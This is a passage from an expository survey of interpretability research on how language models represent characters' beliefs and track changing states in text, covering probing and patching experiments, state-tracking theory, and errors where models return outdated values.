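When Ann moves, the event counts as a fact, but it counts as part of what Carl believes only if he watches. Texts often leave $C_i$ unstated and mention only who was in the room.

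Psychologists test whether children can distinguish a character's belief from reality with stories like the one about Maxi, who doesn't see someone move his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) found that linear probes could read different characters' beliefs from a model's activations, and that altering these representations greatly changed the model's performance on such tests. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, probes on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B recovered the main character's belief separately from the state of the world.

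### Looking up what a character believes

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a model finds a character's belief. They wrote a set of simple stories called CausalToM. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Bob has a belief about what is in the bottle, but he has none about the cup unless the story says that he can see Carla. The prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" when a character has no belief about a container.

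They tested 15 models and analysed the three that got over 80 per cent right both with and without statements about who could see whom: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each experiment used 80 cases.

In all three models they found a pattern that they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a tag. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to some content. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token. When an attention head matches the pointer with the address, it brings the content forward. To work out what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model goes through four steps:

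1. It gives Bob, the bottle and the beer ordering IDs that mark them as the first character, first object and first drink. Carla, the cup and the coffee get IDs that mark them as second.
2. At "beer", it places copies of the IDs for Bob and the bottle next to the ID for the beer.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies their IDs to the last token. These match the copies at "beer", so the model fetches the beer's ID.
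4. It uses this ID as a pointer back to "beer" and fetches the word itself.

The evidence for the last step comes from moving the last token's vector from another story into the original one. In the original story the answer was "coffee", the second drink. The other story had different drinks, and the answer was "tea", the first drink. In Llama-3-70B, moving the vector after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector held the word itself. Moving it at layers between 34 and 52 produced "beer", the first drink in the original story, although neither question had that answer. At those layers the vector must have held "the first drink" rather than a particular word.

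To test the IDs at the drinks, Prakash and colleagues reversed the two sentences of a story, which changes each drink's IDs but not the drink. They then replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" in the original story with the vectors at the same words in the reversed one. The model then answered "beer" when the correct answer was "coffee". Swapping the IDs at the characters and objects also switched the answer, but only when the researchers held the vectors at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the vectors at the drinks also changed to carry the swapped IDs, and the pointer still matched the right address.

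### When one character can see another

If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, he should believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a separate lookback. The model creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom, leaves one copy there, and carries another to later tokens. Those tokens use the ID to fetch information about Carla.

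They tested this by copying vectors from a story where the character could see the other's actions into one where she could not, which should change the model's answer from "unknown" to a drink. Copying the vectors at the visibility sentence worked at layers 10 to 23, and copying those at the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when both sets were copied together. This fits a lookback, because changing only the address or only the pointer would stop them from matching.

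It is less certain what the model fetches. The evidence is consistent with it fetching Carla's ordering ID, but stories with two characters aren't enough to establish this. In stories with three characters, all three models handled the cases where no character could see another, but none consistently gave correct answers about who had seen what.

In stories like the one about Bob and Carla, each container holds only one thing, so a character is either right about it or has no belief. Carl's case is harder because he is wrong about Ann. Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their experiments in Llama-3-70B on BigToM, a benchmark that includes false beliefs. They found similar lookbacks at similar layers, but the model held the IDs in different directions of the residual stream.

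### When belief and fact conflict

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, put a belief and the fact that contradicts it in one text: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They asked the model either what Anna thinks or what is true. To find where the model separates the two, they trained a small set of directions, called a subspace, so that swapping only that part of a vector between two texts changed the answer as much as possible.

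One such subspace, which the paper calls a value slot, holds the colour. When trained on questions about Anna's belief, it also changed answers about the real cup, with 87 to 95 per cent of its full effect in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The value slot holds a value without marking it as belief or fact, whereas an individual slot is a record of Anna or the cup.

Another subspace, which the researchers call a router, selects which version the model reads at the end of the question. To check that the router doesn't carry a colour, they copied it in from a text about a different object in a different colour. The model then switched between the original cup's believed and real colours in every case, and never gave the other object's colour. Removing the router for belief from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96 per cent to zero, and removing the router for reality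 cut its accuracy on reality questions from 100 to 2 per cent. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

A probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could still detect from the vector at a colour word whether the colour came from the belief or the fact, but the subspace that controls the answer doesn't separate the two.

Steele and colleagues also tested beliefs that the text doesn't state. In these texts, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99 per cent of cases. The model largely used the same value slot for stated and inferred beliefs.

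One of their tests involved an update, though it looked only at answers from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The text stated a character's belief about an object's colour, and then someone repainted the object. When the character saw the repainting, the model correctly gave the new colour as her belief 91 per cent of the time. When she didn't see it, the model correctly gave the old colour 84 per cent of the time.

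### Mental spaces and opaque reports

Ann can live in one city in reality and another in a belief, a novel or a memory. Linguists disagree about whether these cases work the same way. Gilles Fauconnier argued that they do. In his theory, phrases such as "in the painting", "Alice believes" and "yesterday" each set up a mental space, a partial set of facts with links to entities in other spaces.

Formal semantics, which describes meaning with logic, treats these phrases separately because they permit different inferences. "Yesterday" shifts the time at which a sentence has to be true, while "if things were different" brings in other possible worlds. Belief is a special case because replacing one name with another for the same person can make a true sentence false. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, and Superman is Clark Kent, but it doesn't follow that she believes Clark Kent can fly.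 Philosophers call such a context referentially opaque. "Yesterday" doesn't have this effect. If Superman was in Paris yesterday, so was Clark Kent.

Even belief reports have a reading that allows the replacement. A speaker might mean that Lois believes of a certain man that he can fly, whatever name she knows him by. *Puzzles of Existential Generalisation from Type-theoretic Perspective* (2022) calls this the *de re* reading and notes that replacement fails only on the *de dicto* reading.

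Fauconnier explains opacity with a principle that isn't specific to belief. His Access Principle says that a speaker can pick out an entity in one space by describing its counterpart in another. For example, in the sentence "In the portrait, the bald man has thick hair", "the bald man" describes the real man but picks out his counterpart in the portrait, who has thick hair. Similarly, the name "Clark Kent" may identify the flying man in reality but not in Lois's beliefs.

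Opacity also complicates one of the five criteria for an individual slot, that every name and role for the individual leads to it. If Carl doesn't know that Ann is Bob's sister, a model should treat "Bob's sister" as Ann when asked where Bob's sister lives, but not when asked where Carl thinks Bob's sister lives.

### Nine kinds of context

In the July 2026 preprint *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han tested whether language models handle such contexts separately or together. The contexts were paintings, beliefs, dreams, films, the past, yesterday, hypotheticals, possibilities and reported speech. In a typical text, a cup was blue in reality but green in a painting, and a short last sentence mentioned the cup again. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes at the final "cup" identified the real colour 96 per cent of the time and the colour in the other context 94 per cent of the time,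 compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

To test whether the model uses a common router, they trained a subspace to switch the answer in one kind of context and applied it unchanged to others. This test covered five kinds, not all nine. They report the result as a transfer index:

$$T=\frac{f_{\text{other}}-f_{\text{random}}}{f_{\text{same}}-f_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $f$ is the share of answers that switch. For $f_{\text{other}}$, the subspace comes from another kind of context. For $f_{\text{same}}$, it comes from the same kind, and for $f_{\text{random}}$, it is a random subspace of the same size. If $f_{\text{other}}$ is 83 per cent, $f_{\text{same}}$ is 100 per cent and $f_{\text{random}}$ is 33 per cent, the index is 50/67, or about 0.75.

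| Model | Mean index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

Steele and colleagues set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism. All three means reached it, but some individual runs of Qwen and Falcon3 did not. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred least well.

Other controls tested whether the router was specific to colours or particular objects. A direction that separated reality from a painting at "cup" also did so at "bowl" in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. Another, which separated reality from a film, transferred between properties such as hair, wealth and height. But the difference between the average vectors for the two contexts switched answers in Qwen no more often than a random direction. Only a trained subspace gave full control, and training might find a way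 of controlling answers that the model doesn't normally use. Removing the belief and reality routers in the larger models gives better evidence of what those models normally use, but only for those two contexts.

Model size is a more serious problem for the belief result. The transfer test used models of about three billion parameters, and the belief paper reports that models this small don't reliably keep a belief apart from a conflicting fact. In some later experiments, which used models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, a combined context such as "Alice used to believe" had its own router but shared the value slot. Models handled "might believe" badly, often answering with the colour from the person's actual belief. The two papers have the same authors, so neither is an independent check on the other.

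In the transfer test and in a comparison of probes, belief was no further from hypotheticals than other kinds of context were. Steele and colleagues take this as support for Fauconnier's theory as a description of language models, though not of English. The result doesn't refute the formal view even for models, because models could select a version of an entity the same way in every kind of context but apply different rules about what follows within each. Testing those rules would require sentences that replace one name with another for the same person. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) sets up a test with such sentence pairs, but Steele and colleagues didn't include any, and they state that they haven't tested opacity itself.

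### Values reread from the text

Despite the name "value slot", Steele and colleagues say that the models reread values from the text when a question needs them and don't keep them in a lasting register, which resembles the log more than the table. In texts about two objects, probes at one object's name identified that object's colours only 7 to 9 percentage points better than the other object's. This advantage was gone after about 16 filler sentences.

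Another experiment bears on whether the model uses the same record to answer every question about an object. The text said that blue and green things go to Anna and that red and brown things go to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, changing one subspace switched every answer about an object's colour but no answer about who would get it. Changing another switched every answer about the recipient but only 32 per cent of the answers about colour. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where changing the colour subspace also switched 49 per cent of the answers about the recipient. If the model used a single record for both questions, changing that record should change both answers. But the subspaces may act on separate copies that the model makes from a common source, so the experiment doesn't rule out a shared record earlier in the computation.

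### Sensitivity to wording

A model that tracks Carl's belief should do so however the text is worded. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, used probes to compare representations of belief across models and prompts. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models*, these representations improve with model size and instruction tuning. The representation of what is true stays fairly stable when the prompt changes, but the representation of another person's belief is sensitive even to changes that shouldn't matter. Editing the activations can correct some of the resulting errors. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) concludes that models' representations of whether a statement is true rely on superficial resemblance.

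The routers do better on this point, at least within short, artificial texts. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced". But when Steele and colleagues varied the wording of all nine contexts, their probes' best accuracy on the alternative colour fell from 89–95 per cent to 69–84 per cent.

Accuracy can also depend on the type of story. In the belief paper, Steele and colleagues asked models what one character thinks another believes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 88 per cent of the time when the characters disagreed about an object's colour, but only 57 to 65 per cent of the time when someone had moved an object, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did well on both types.

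Some errors about beliefs result from errors about events. For example, a model may get Carl's belief wrong because it has lost track of where Ann was when he last saw her. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) separates the two kinds of error by giving models a reliable record of the state of the world. With that record, models had much less difficulty with beliefs than earlier tests had suggested.

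## What happens when the text reports a change

When a text reports that Ann has moved to York, a model could handle the change in two ways. It could update a record of who lives where after every sentence, as the table program overwrites a row. Or it could leave the earlier sentences as they are and work out Ann's city only when a question requires it, as the log program does. Causal masking prevents the model from later changing the vector at "Leeds", but the model could still keep a current record by storing everyone's city in a new vector at the end of each sentence.

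A probe should be able to distinguish the two strategies. If a model updates its representation of each person as it reads, a probe at the end of the text should find Bob's city as easily as Ann's, whoever the question is about. If the model works out the answer only when it reads the question, a probe should find only that answer, and only after the question has named someone.

### Early evidence for a running picture

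In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether two transformers, BART and T5, represent a situation as it changes over a text. They trained the models further on stories about people draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid, and on text games in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. They then trained probes to recover the situation at the end of each text from the models' representations. In the beaker stories, the probes recovered the state of a given beaker about 75 per cent of the time in both models, but the states of all the beakers in only 8 per cent of cases for BART and 14 per cent for T5. Editing the representations predictably changed what the models wrote next.

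The result is weaker than it looks because assuming that nothing had changed would have given the right contents for 63 per cent of the beakers. BART and T5 also differ from models with causal masking, because their encoders let every token attend to later ones. The probes found a beaker's final contents in the representations of the words that first described it, and a model with causal masking can't update those representations when later text reports a change.

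### Scores on the box task

Kim and Schuster found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 could follow changes in the box task to some extent, while the similar GPT-3 seemed unable to. They suspected that training on code made the difference, because a programmer must track the current values of variables. Kim and colleagues tested this with pairs of open models that reportedly differed only in their further training. Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on 500 billion more tokens of mostly code, did better than Llama 2 on changed boxes at 13 and 70 billion parameters, but only slightly better at 7 billion. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also tuned to follow instructions, got 65 per cent of the changed boxes right.

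Training on mathematics had no consistent benefit. FLoat-7B, which was trained on arithmetic, did much better than Llama-7B on boxes whose contents never change. On boxes whose contents did change, it got 6 per cent right and Llama-7B got 4 per cent. Neither beat a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned together with the box. Evidently, a model can get better at retrieving a fixed pairing without becoming able to update it.

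Tang and colleagues report scores on their reworded version of the task, where an answer counts only if it names exactly the right objects. The columns show how many operations affected the box in question, and the scores are percentages:

| Model and prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, no worked examples | 5 | 23 | 5 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no worked examples | 29 | 56 | 27 | 43 | 30 | 50 | 26 |
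| Llama-3.1-70B, two worked examples | 91 | 74 | 72 | 66 | 69 | 67 | 57 |

When the prompt has no worked examples, scores are low partly because of empty boxes. The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", and CodeLlama-13B often fails to continue with "nothing". Leaving out empty boxes raises its score after one operation from 5 to 13 per cent. Even so, Tang and colleagues studied the model's internal workings mainly in a setting where it usually gets the full answer wrong. For many experiments, they therefore kept only texts where the first object the model named was correct.

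### The answer appears after the question

To distinguish the two strategies, Tang and colleagues used two kinds of probe at the last token of the question. The global probes described earlier predict which box holds each object, while local probes predict only whether each object is in the box the question is about. For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes were right less than 30 per cent of the time in CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. The local probes were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Other probes accurately identified which objects the text had mentioned. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

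Choosing among eight options is harder than answering yes or no, so the gap between 30 and 90 overstates the difference. The local probes detected only 63 per cent of the objects in the box, and 57 per cent of their "present" predictions were correct. But both figures are far higher than the 29 and 13 per cent for the similar probes described earlier, which worked at the box numbers in the operations, before the question. A box's contents are therefore much easier to read once the question has named the box. Probing at the full stop just before the question worked no better than probing at the question's last token.

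The model might still process the changes in order, across successive layers, after the question arrives. In that case, probes for the box's earlier contents should reach their highest accuracy in earlier layers than probes for its final contents. Tang and colleagues found no such order. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant information from the whole text in parallel. Their probes were linear, so they could have missed a running record of the box's contents stored in a nonlinear form, but their experiments on single operations also fit this conclusion.

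### Putting, removing and moving

A sentence such as "Put the watch into Box 1" adds an object to a box. Tang and colleagues traced the attention heads that lead CodeLlama-13B to answer "watch" and compared them with the heads that retrieve an object from the opening description. Both circuits have four groups of heads, like the retrieval circuit described earlier. They share many heads at the last token but few at the box numbers. But the heads that first link an object to its box are largely interchangeable between the circuits, and both circuits pass on the object's position in the same directions of the residual stream. The model therefore processes a put sentence much like another line of the opening description.

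This works for retrieving one object, but a correct answer names every object in the box. CodeLlama-13B usually named either the objects from the opening description or the ones added later, rarely both. The first object in its answer was right 91 per cent of the time, but the complete answer was right only 19 per cent of the time.

To study removals, Tang and colleagues compared the model's score for each object with and without a removal sentence in the text. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most of the objects mentioned. The removed object's score rose much less, so it fell in the ranking. It also fell, though less, when the sentence removed it from a box that the question didn't ask about.

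This happens because the model relies on a tag at the object's name rather than at the box number, as the erasure experiment described earlier showed. A tag at "candle" can mark the candle as removed without recording which box it came from, so it suppresses "candle" in answers about every box. This causes no errors in the standard task, because no two boxes hold the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues found signs of the same suppression in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, including two whose pretraining they describe as free of code.

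CodeLlama-13B also has information at the box number about which object left which box, and using it would avoid the problem. But this information becomes harder to read with probes as the list of operations grows, while the tag at the object's name stays easy to read.

When an object moves, the model combines the two operations. It tags the object as removed and marks it as present at the number of its new box. This account does not explain how the model keeps the removal tag from also suppressing the object in the new box.

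### Three predicted failures

If removal suppresses an object everywhere, a model should fail in some situations that the standard task never includes. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such situations. In one, Box 0 holds a pill, and Box 3 holds a jar and another pill. The pill in Box 0 is removed, and the model has to list the contents of Box 3. The correct answer is the jar and the pill, but if the removal tag applies everywhere, the model would leave out the pill.

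In another situation, the text says to remove a hat from Box 0 although the only hat is in Box 3. In the remaining one, it removes a peach from one box and then puts it into another. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object. It also shows how often erasing the removal tag at the object's name, in the most effective single layer, brought the object back in the texts where the model had failed:

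| Situation | Failures, 13B | Failures, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object isn't in the box named | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Another box has an object with the same name | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text puts the object back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The two pills are the clearest case because they are separate individuals of the same kind, like Felix and Morris, so removing one shouldn't affect the other. But the model suppresses the word "pill", which is the same for both. The hat is a less clear case, because the instruction assumes that Box 0 contains a hat, and a human reader might suppose that the writer had mixed up the boxes.

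The repairs confirm that the tag causes many of these errors, but the experimenter must already know which tag to erase. They work less well for the returned peach, probably because the model must also work out that the peach was put back after being removed. The 70B model failed in only about 1 per cent of those texts, so its repair rate of 50 per cent is based on about three cases.

### Following a swap

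A text can report that two boxes swapped contents without naming the objects again. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied short texts of this kind. In a typical one, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. R and S then swap contents, and the question is what R holds.

Suppose the model has given tag 0 to R and the rabbit, 1 to S and the sock, and 2 to T and the toy. With a running picture, it would pair R with the sock as soon as it read about the swap. Oh and Demberg propose that it leaves the original pairs alone and changes the tag it searches for when it answers. After a swap of boxes $i$ and $j$, a question about the box with tag $k$ leads to a search for the object with tag $\rho_{i,j}(k)$, where

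$$\rho_{i,j}(i)=j,\qquad \rho_{i,j}(j)=i,\qquad \rho_{i,j}(k)=k\ \text{ for every other box}$$

A question about R starts with tag 0, the swap changes this to 1, and the object with tag 1 is the sock.

They tested this on Gemma 2 9B by moving activations between texts. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from the word "sock" in the opening description. If the model had built a new representation after the swap, that information should have come through the updated label of Box R. Information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence and the question. Replacing the vector at the end of the swap sentence affected the answer about one box, while replacing the one at the end of the question had a stronger effect and changed the answers about all three.

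When all but a circuit of 38 of the model's 672 attention heads were fixed at their average output, the correct object still scored highest among the candidates 89 per cent of the time. The full model scored 100 per cent, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34 per cent, about what guessing among three objects would give. One group of heads in the circuit determines which part of the text the model attends to. When Oh and Demberg copied this group's attention pattern from a text that listed R and S in the opposite order, the model shifted strongly towards "rabbit". Copying it from a text with different objects in the same order made little difference, so the pattern specifies a location rather than an object.

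Oh and Demberg also found compact circuits in Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the models differed in how this group of heads uses the tags. They shifted the tag in the query at the end of the question, in the keys at the boxes and objects, or in both. If the heads simply match equal tags, changing one side should redirect their attention, and changing both should restore the match. The table shows how often attention switched to the other pair:

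| Model | Query only | Keys only | Both | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 31% | 12% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4% | 14% | 8% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1% | 30% | 34% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 36% | 27% | 12% |

Gemma 2 9B behaves as tag matching predicts. In the Llama models, the keys carry most of the information, and changing both sides doesn't cancel the effect. Oh and Demberg see a weaker form of the Gemma 2 pattern in Gemma 3 12B, but the switch rates in that model are close to those for random changes. The evidence for tag matching therefore comes mainly from one model, although in all four the update seems to happen only at the question.

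The results held with more boxes and with an extra swap that didn't affect the answer. Two swaps that both matter are harder. Suppose the text swaps R and S, and then S and T. Box T now holds the rabbit. To find it with the original tags, the model has to undo the latest swap first, going from T to S, and then the earlier one, from S to R. In the opposite order, it would go from T to S and wrongly answer "sock". For $n$ swaps, the search needs the tag

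$$k'=\rho_1(\rho_2(\dots\rho_n(k)))$$

where $\rho_1$ belongs to the first swap and $\rho_n$ to the last. Picking out the latest sentence about a box isn't enough, because the answer depends on the whole chain.

### Combining changes across layers

Transformers can learn to work through such chains. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models, mostly versions of Pythia and GPT-2, on sequences of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after every rearrangement.

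The trained models don't seem to go through the steps one at a time. Many of them appear to combine neighbouring rearrangements, then combine the results, so that the span doubles with each layer. If $a_t$ is the rearrangement at step $t$, the vector at that step after layer $l$ would hold

$$h_{t,l}=a_{t-2^l+1}\cdots a_t$$

With eight rearrangements, one layer would combine them into pairs, the next would combine the pairs into groups of four, and a third would combine the two groups. This is possible because a series of rearrangements is equivalent to a single rearrangement, so the model can work out the combined effect of steps 5 to 8 before it knows the order after step 4.

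Probes and patching both support this account. Probes could read the final order of longer sequences in deeper layers, and this length grew roughly exponentially. In later layers, the model could also do without the vectors from longer stretches at the start of the sequence. Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which halves the possible answers, and then used a similar doubling method for the rest. These models usually did worse on long sequences. Both types were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, beyond which accuracy dropped sharply. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that a real mechanism may be more complicated than the pattern it matches.

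These models combine changes before producing an answer, whereas CodeLlama-13B seems to gather separate pieces of information. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the texts. A sentence such as "Put the watch into Box 1" names the object, so the model can find "watch" without combining earlier changes. Training may also matter, because Li, Guo and Andreas required a correct state after every step, which ordinary text seldom provides. They leave open whether language models use the doubling method for situations described in everyday language.

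### The limit on fixed depth

The doubling method needs about $\log_2 n$ stages for $n$ changes, which is about seven for a hundred changes and ten for a thousand. A model has a fixed number of layers, so this method must fail when the text reports too many changes. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and colleagues have studied whether any other method could avoid this limit.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers, and with numerical precision that grows only slowly with the length of the text, can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by circuits of constant depth. Tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Computer scientists generally expect that the two classes differ but haven't proved it. If the classes differ, no such transformer can track five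 objects through sequences of every length. Tracking rearrangements of three objects is easier and falls within TC⁰.

Many everyday changes are easier still. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts changes into four levels, using examples from programming:

| Level | In a program | In a story about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| A value set once | `let x = 4` | Ann was born in Leeds |
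| Overwriting with a stated value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Ann moves to York |
| A change based on the old value | `x = x + 5` | Ann moves three doors down |
| Copying or swapping | `x = y` | Ann and Bob swap houses |

When changes overwrite each other, only the latest one counts. If Ann moves to York and then to Bath, she is in Bath, so a model can answer by finding the latest relevant sentence. Under this classification, the put, remove and move sentences that Tang and colleagues used are mostly overwriting, since each gives an object a new place. That would explain why a model can partly succeed at them without combining changes in order.

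The levels don't guarantee success, even for overwriting. The exact limits depend on how precisely a model stores numbers, and transformers probably can't learn to solve some overwriting problems at every length. But the theory is about sequences of unlimited length. Seven doublings would cover a hundred swaps, and many models have dozens of layers. A model that fails on a text with twelve operations probably fails because of what it learned in training rather than because it has too few layers.

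The paper's own training experiments also show the difference between what a design permits and what a model learns. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 changes, learned to set and overwrite values at those lengths but never fully learned swaps. Li, Guo and Andreas had more success with swaps, perhaps because their models, unlike these, received the correct state after every step.

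### Written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can perform more steps in sequence than its fixed number of layers allows in one pass, because each token it writes becomes input for another pass through the network. In the example with two swaps, it can write that R now holds the sock and S the rabbit, and then apply the second swap to that arrangement. Each step then requires only one change, no matter how many came before. Tang and colleagues cite several theoretical and experimental papers that support this explanation.

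They also suggest, but didn't test, a reason unrelated to depth. The information stored at a box number about what left the box fades over a long list of operations. A model that writes down the contents along the way has to rely on that information only over a short stretch.

Written reasoning of this kind is a running picture kept in the text instead of in a single vector. The old descriptions remain in the text, so the model still has to find and read the latest one. A mistake in one description can also carry over to all the later ones, as in the table program. Long sequences also require a lot of text, since writing out sixteen values after each of 64,000 changes would take about a million entries.

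### From small models to frontier models

StateBench, the benchmark that accompanies the four-level classification, includes sequences of that length. Two open 7-billion-parameter models from the Olmo 3 family were about 90 per cent accurate on its overwriting tasks but did no better than chance on swaps, even in the shortest sequences. Success with a single swap among three boxes, as in Gemma 2 9B, is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow longer chains. Small models also did much better when a sequence was written as sentences about "magic numbers" than when the same sequence described spreadsheet cells.

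*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also tested four frontier models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well at setting and overwriting values. Their accuracy on swaps and on changes based on an old value fell to the level of guessing once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The scores are for final answers, so they don't separate what a model computes internally from what it works out in writing.

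Frontier models could succeed at overwriting with either a table or a log, since both give the same answers. Researchers outside the companies can't examine these models' activations, and the detailed experiments only cover models up to 70 billion parameters. Removal tags caused fewer failures in the 70B model than in the 13B model, and almost none for returned objects, but these are only two models, and they differ in training as well as size. The three removal tests require only a model's answers, so anyone could run them on a frontier model. StateBench can't distinguish the two strategies because its sequences set, copy and swap values but never remove an object.

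## Why old values return after an update

Suppose a text says that Ann lived in Leeds, then moved to York and later to Bath, and that Bob lives in Hull. If a model is asked where Ann lives now and answers "Hull", it has confused her with Bob. If it answers "York", it has the right person and attribute but an outdated value. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this second mistake stale binding. A plainer name is an old-value error.

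A model can also return an old value without having forgotten the new one. It has forgotten that Ann lives in Bath if nothing in its activations distinguishes Bath from other cities. But a model that answers "York" may still hold both cities and output the wrong one, and the answer alone doesn't show which of these happened.

### Hundreds of updates

In psychology, "proactive interference" means that earlier learning disrupts memory for something learned later. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts a test of this for language models. Each text updates the values of up to 46 keys, categories such as "visual art" or "landform". The value for "visual art" might go from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat to seascape, with updates to other keys in between. The model must then give the latest value of each key.

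With 46 keys, Wang and Sun varied the number of values per key from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of that number, $n$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a - b\log n$$

Accuracy therefore falls by about as many percentage points between 10 and 20 values as between 100 and 200. It declined more slowly in larger models, but a longer context window made no significant difference. When the updates came in a fixed sequence instead of a random order, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a limit that varied by model, then dropped abruptly to almost zero.

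More updates also make a text longer, so Wang and Sun kept the length fixed and varied how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right about two keys, but its accuracy fell below 5 per cent when it had to report all 46. Length can't explain that drop, but the test varied how many answers the model had to give, not how many old values competed with each answer.

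Telling a model to forget all earlier updates to a key raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and the wrong answers then clustered among the values given just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange worked better. It consisted of a question about the current values, an invented answer, and a new task containing the remaining updates. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45.

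### Recalling the first value and the latest

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models similar texts and asked for either the first or the latest value of a category. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94 per cent on both questions. With 300 values, it fell to 25 per cent for the first value and 3 per cent for the latest. Over the whole range, every model did better on the first value, whereas people in comparable experiments usually forget the older value more easily.

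The gap varied widely between models. Out of a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. Larger models were better at recalling first values but not reliably better at recalling latest values, which conflicts with Wang and Sun's result. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that their wider mix of model designs explains the difference. They also had to estimate the sizes of proprietary models.

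Of 9,753 wrong answers to the question about the latest value, 56 per cent gave an earlier value from the same category, 43 per cent gave no value, and fewer than 1 per cent gave a value from another category. Chattaraj and Raj propose that early tokens have an advantage because every later token can attend to them, but they didn't examine attention.

### Texts of equal length

Guo and colleagues separated the effect of the number of old values from that of text length more directly. They gave Qwen2.5-7B texts of 20, 40 or 80 lines in which one variable received several values and the other lines were unrelated. In the 20-line texts, accuracy was 91 per cent with two old values and 51 per cent with eight. In the 80-line texts, it was 70 per cent with two and 38 per cent with eight. The model was almost always right when a text of the same length set the variable only once. In 331 of its 333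 wrong answers, it gave an old value of the right variable, and in the other two it copied a different value from the text.

Larger models made the same mistake after more updates. When 320-line texts contained 64 old values, Qwen2.5-72B got 11 of 50 texts wrong and GPT-4o got 7, always by giving an old value. Both answered correctly on every text of that length that had no old values. In another test with 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value for 32 of 36 texts even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasoned at greater length, answered all 36 correctly. That test asked for a single value, so it may have been easier than reporting values for dozens of categories.

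Old values account for a smaller share of the errors in some other tasks. When Guo and colleagues applied the same strict definition to the box task, only 26 per cent of wrong answers exactly matched an earlier state of the box.

### Warehouse and software logs

Guo and colleagues also wrote long logs for a warehouse and a software-release system. Each log tracks 16 slots with one item in each, and its 2,048 operations move items around cycles of two to four slots. Some operations are marked as tests or as aborted, and the model must ignore them. At the end of the log, the model must name the item in one slot.

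GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly for 9 of 40 logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 for 18. When the prompt listed the final contents of the slots instead, both models got all 40 right. They could evidently report the current state when given it, but often failed to work it out from the log.

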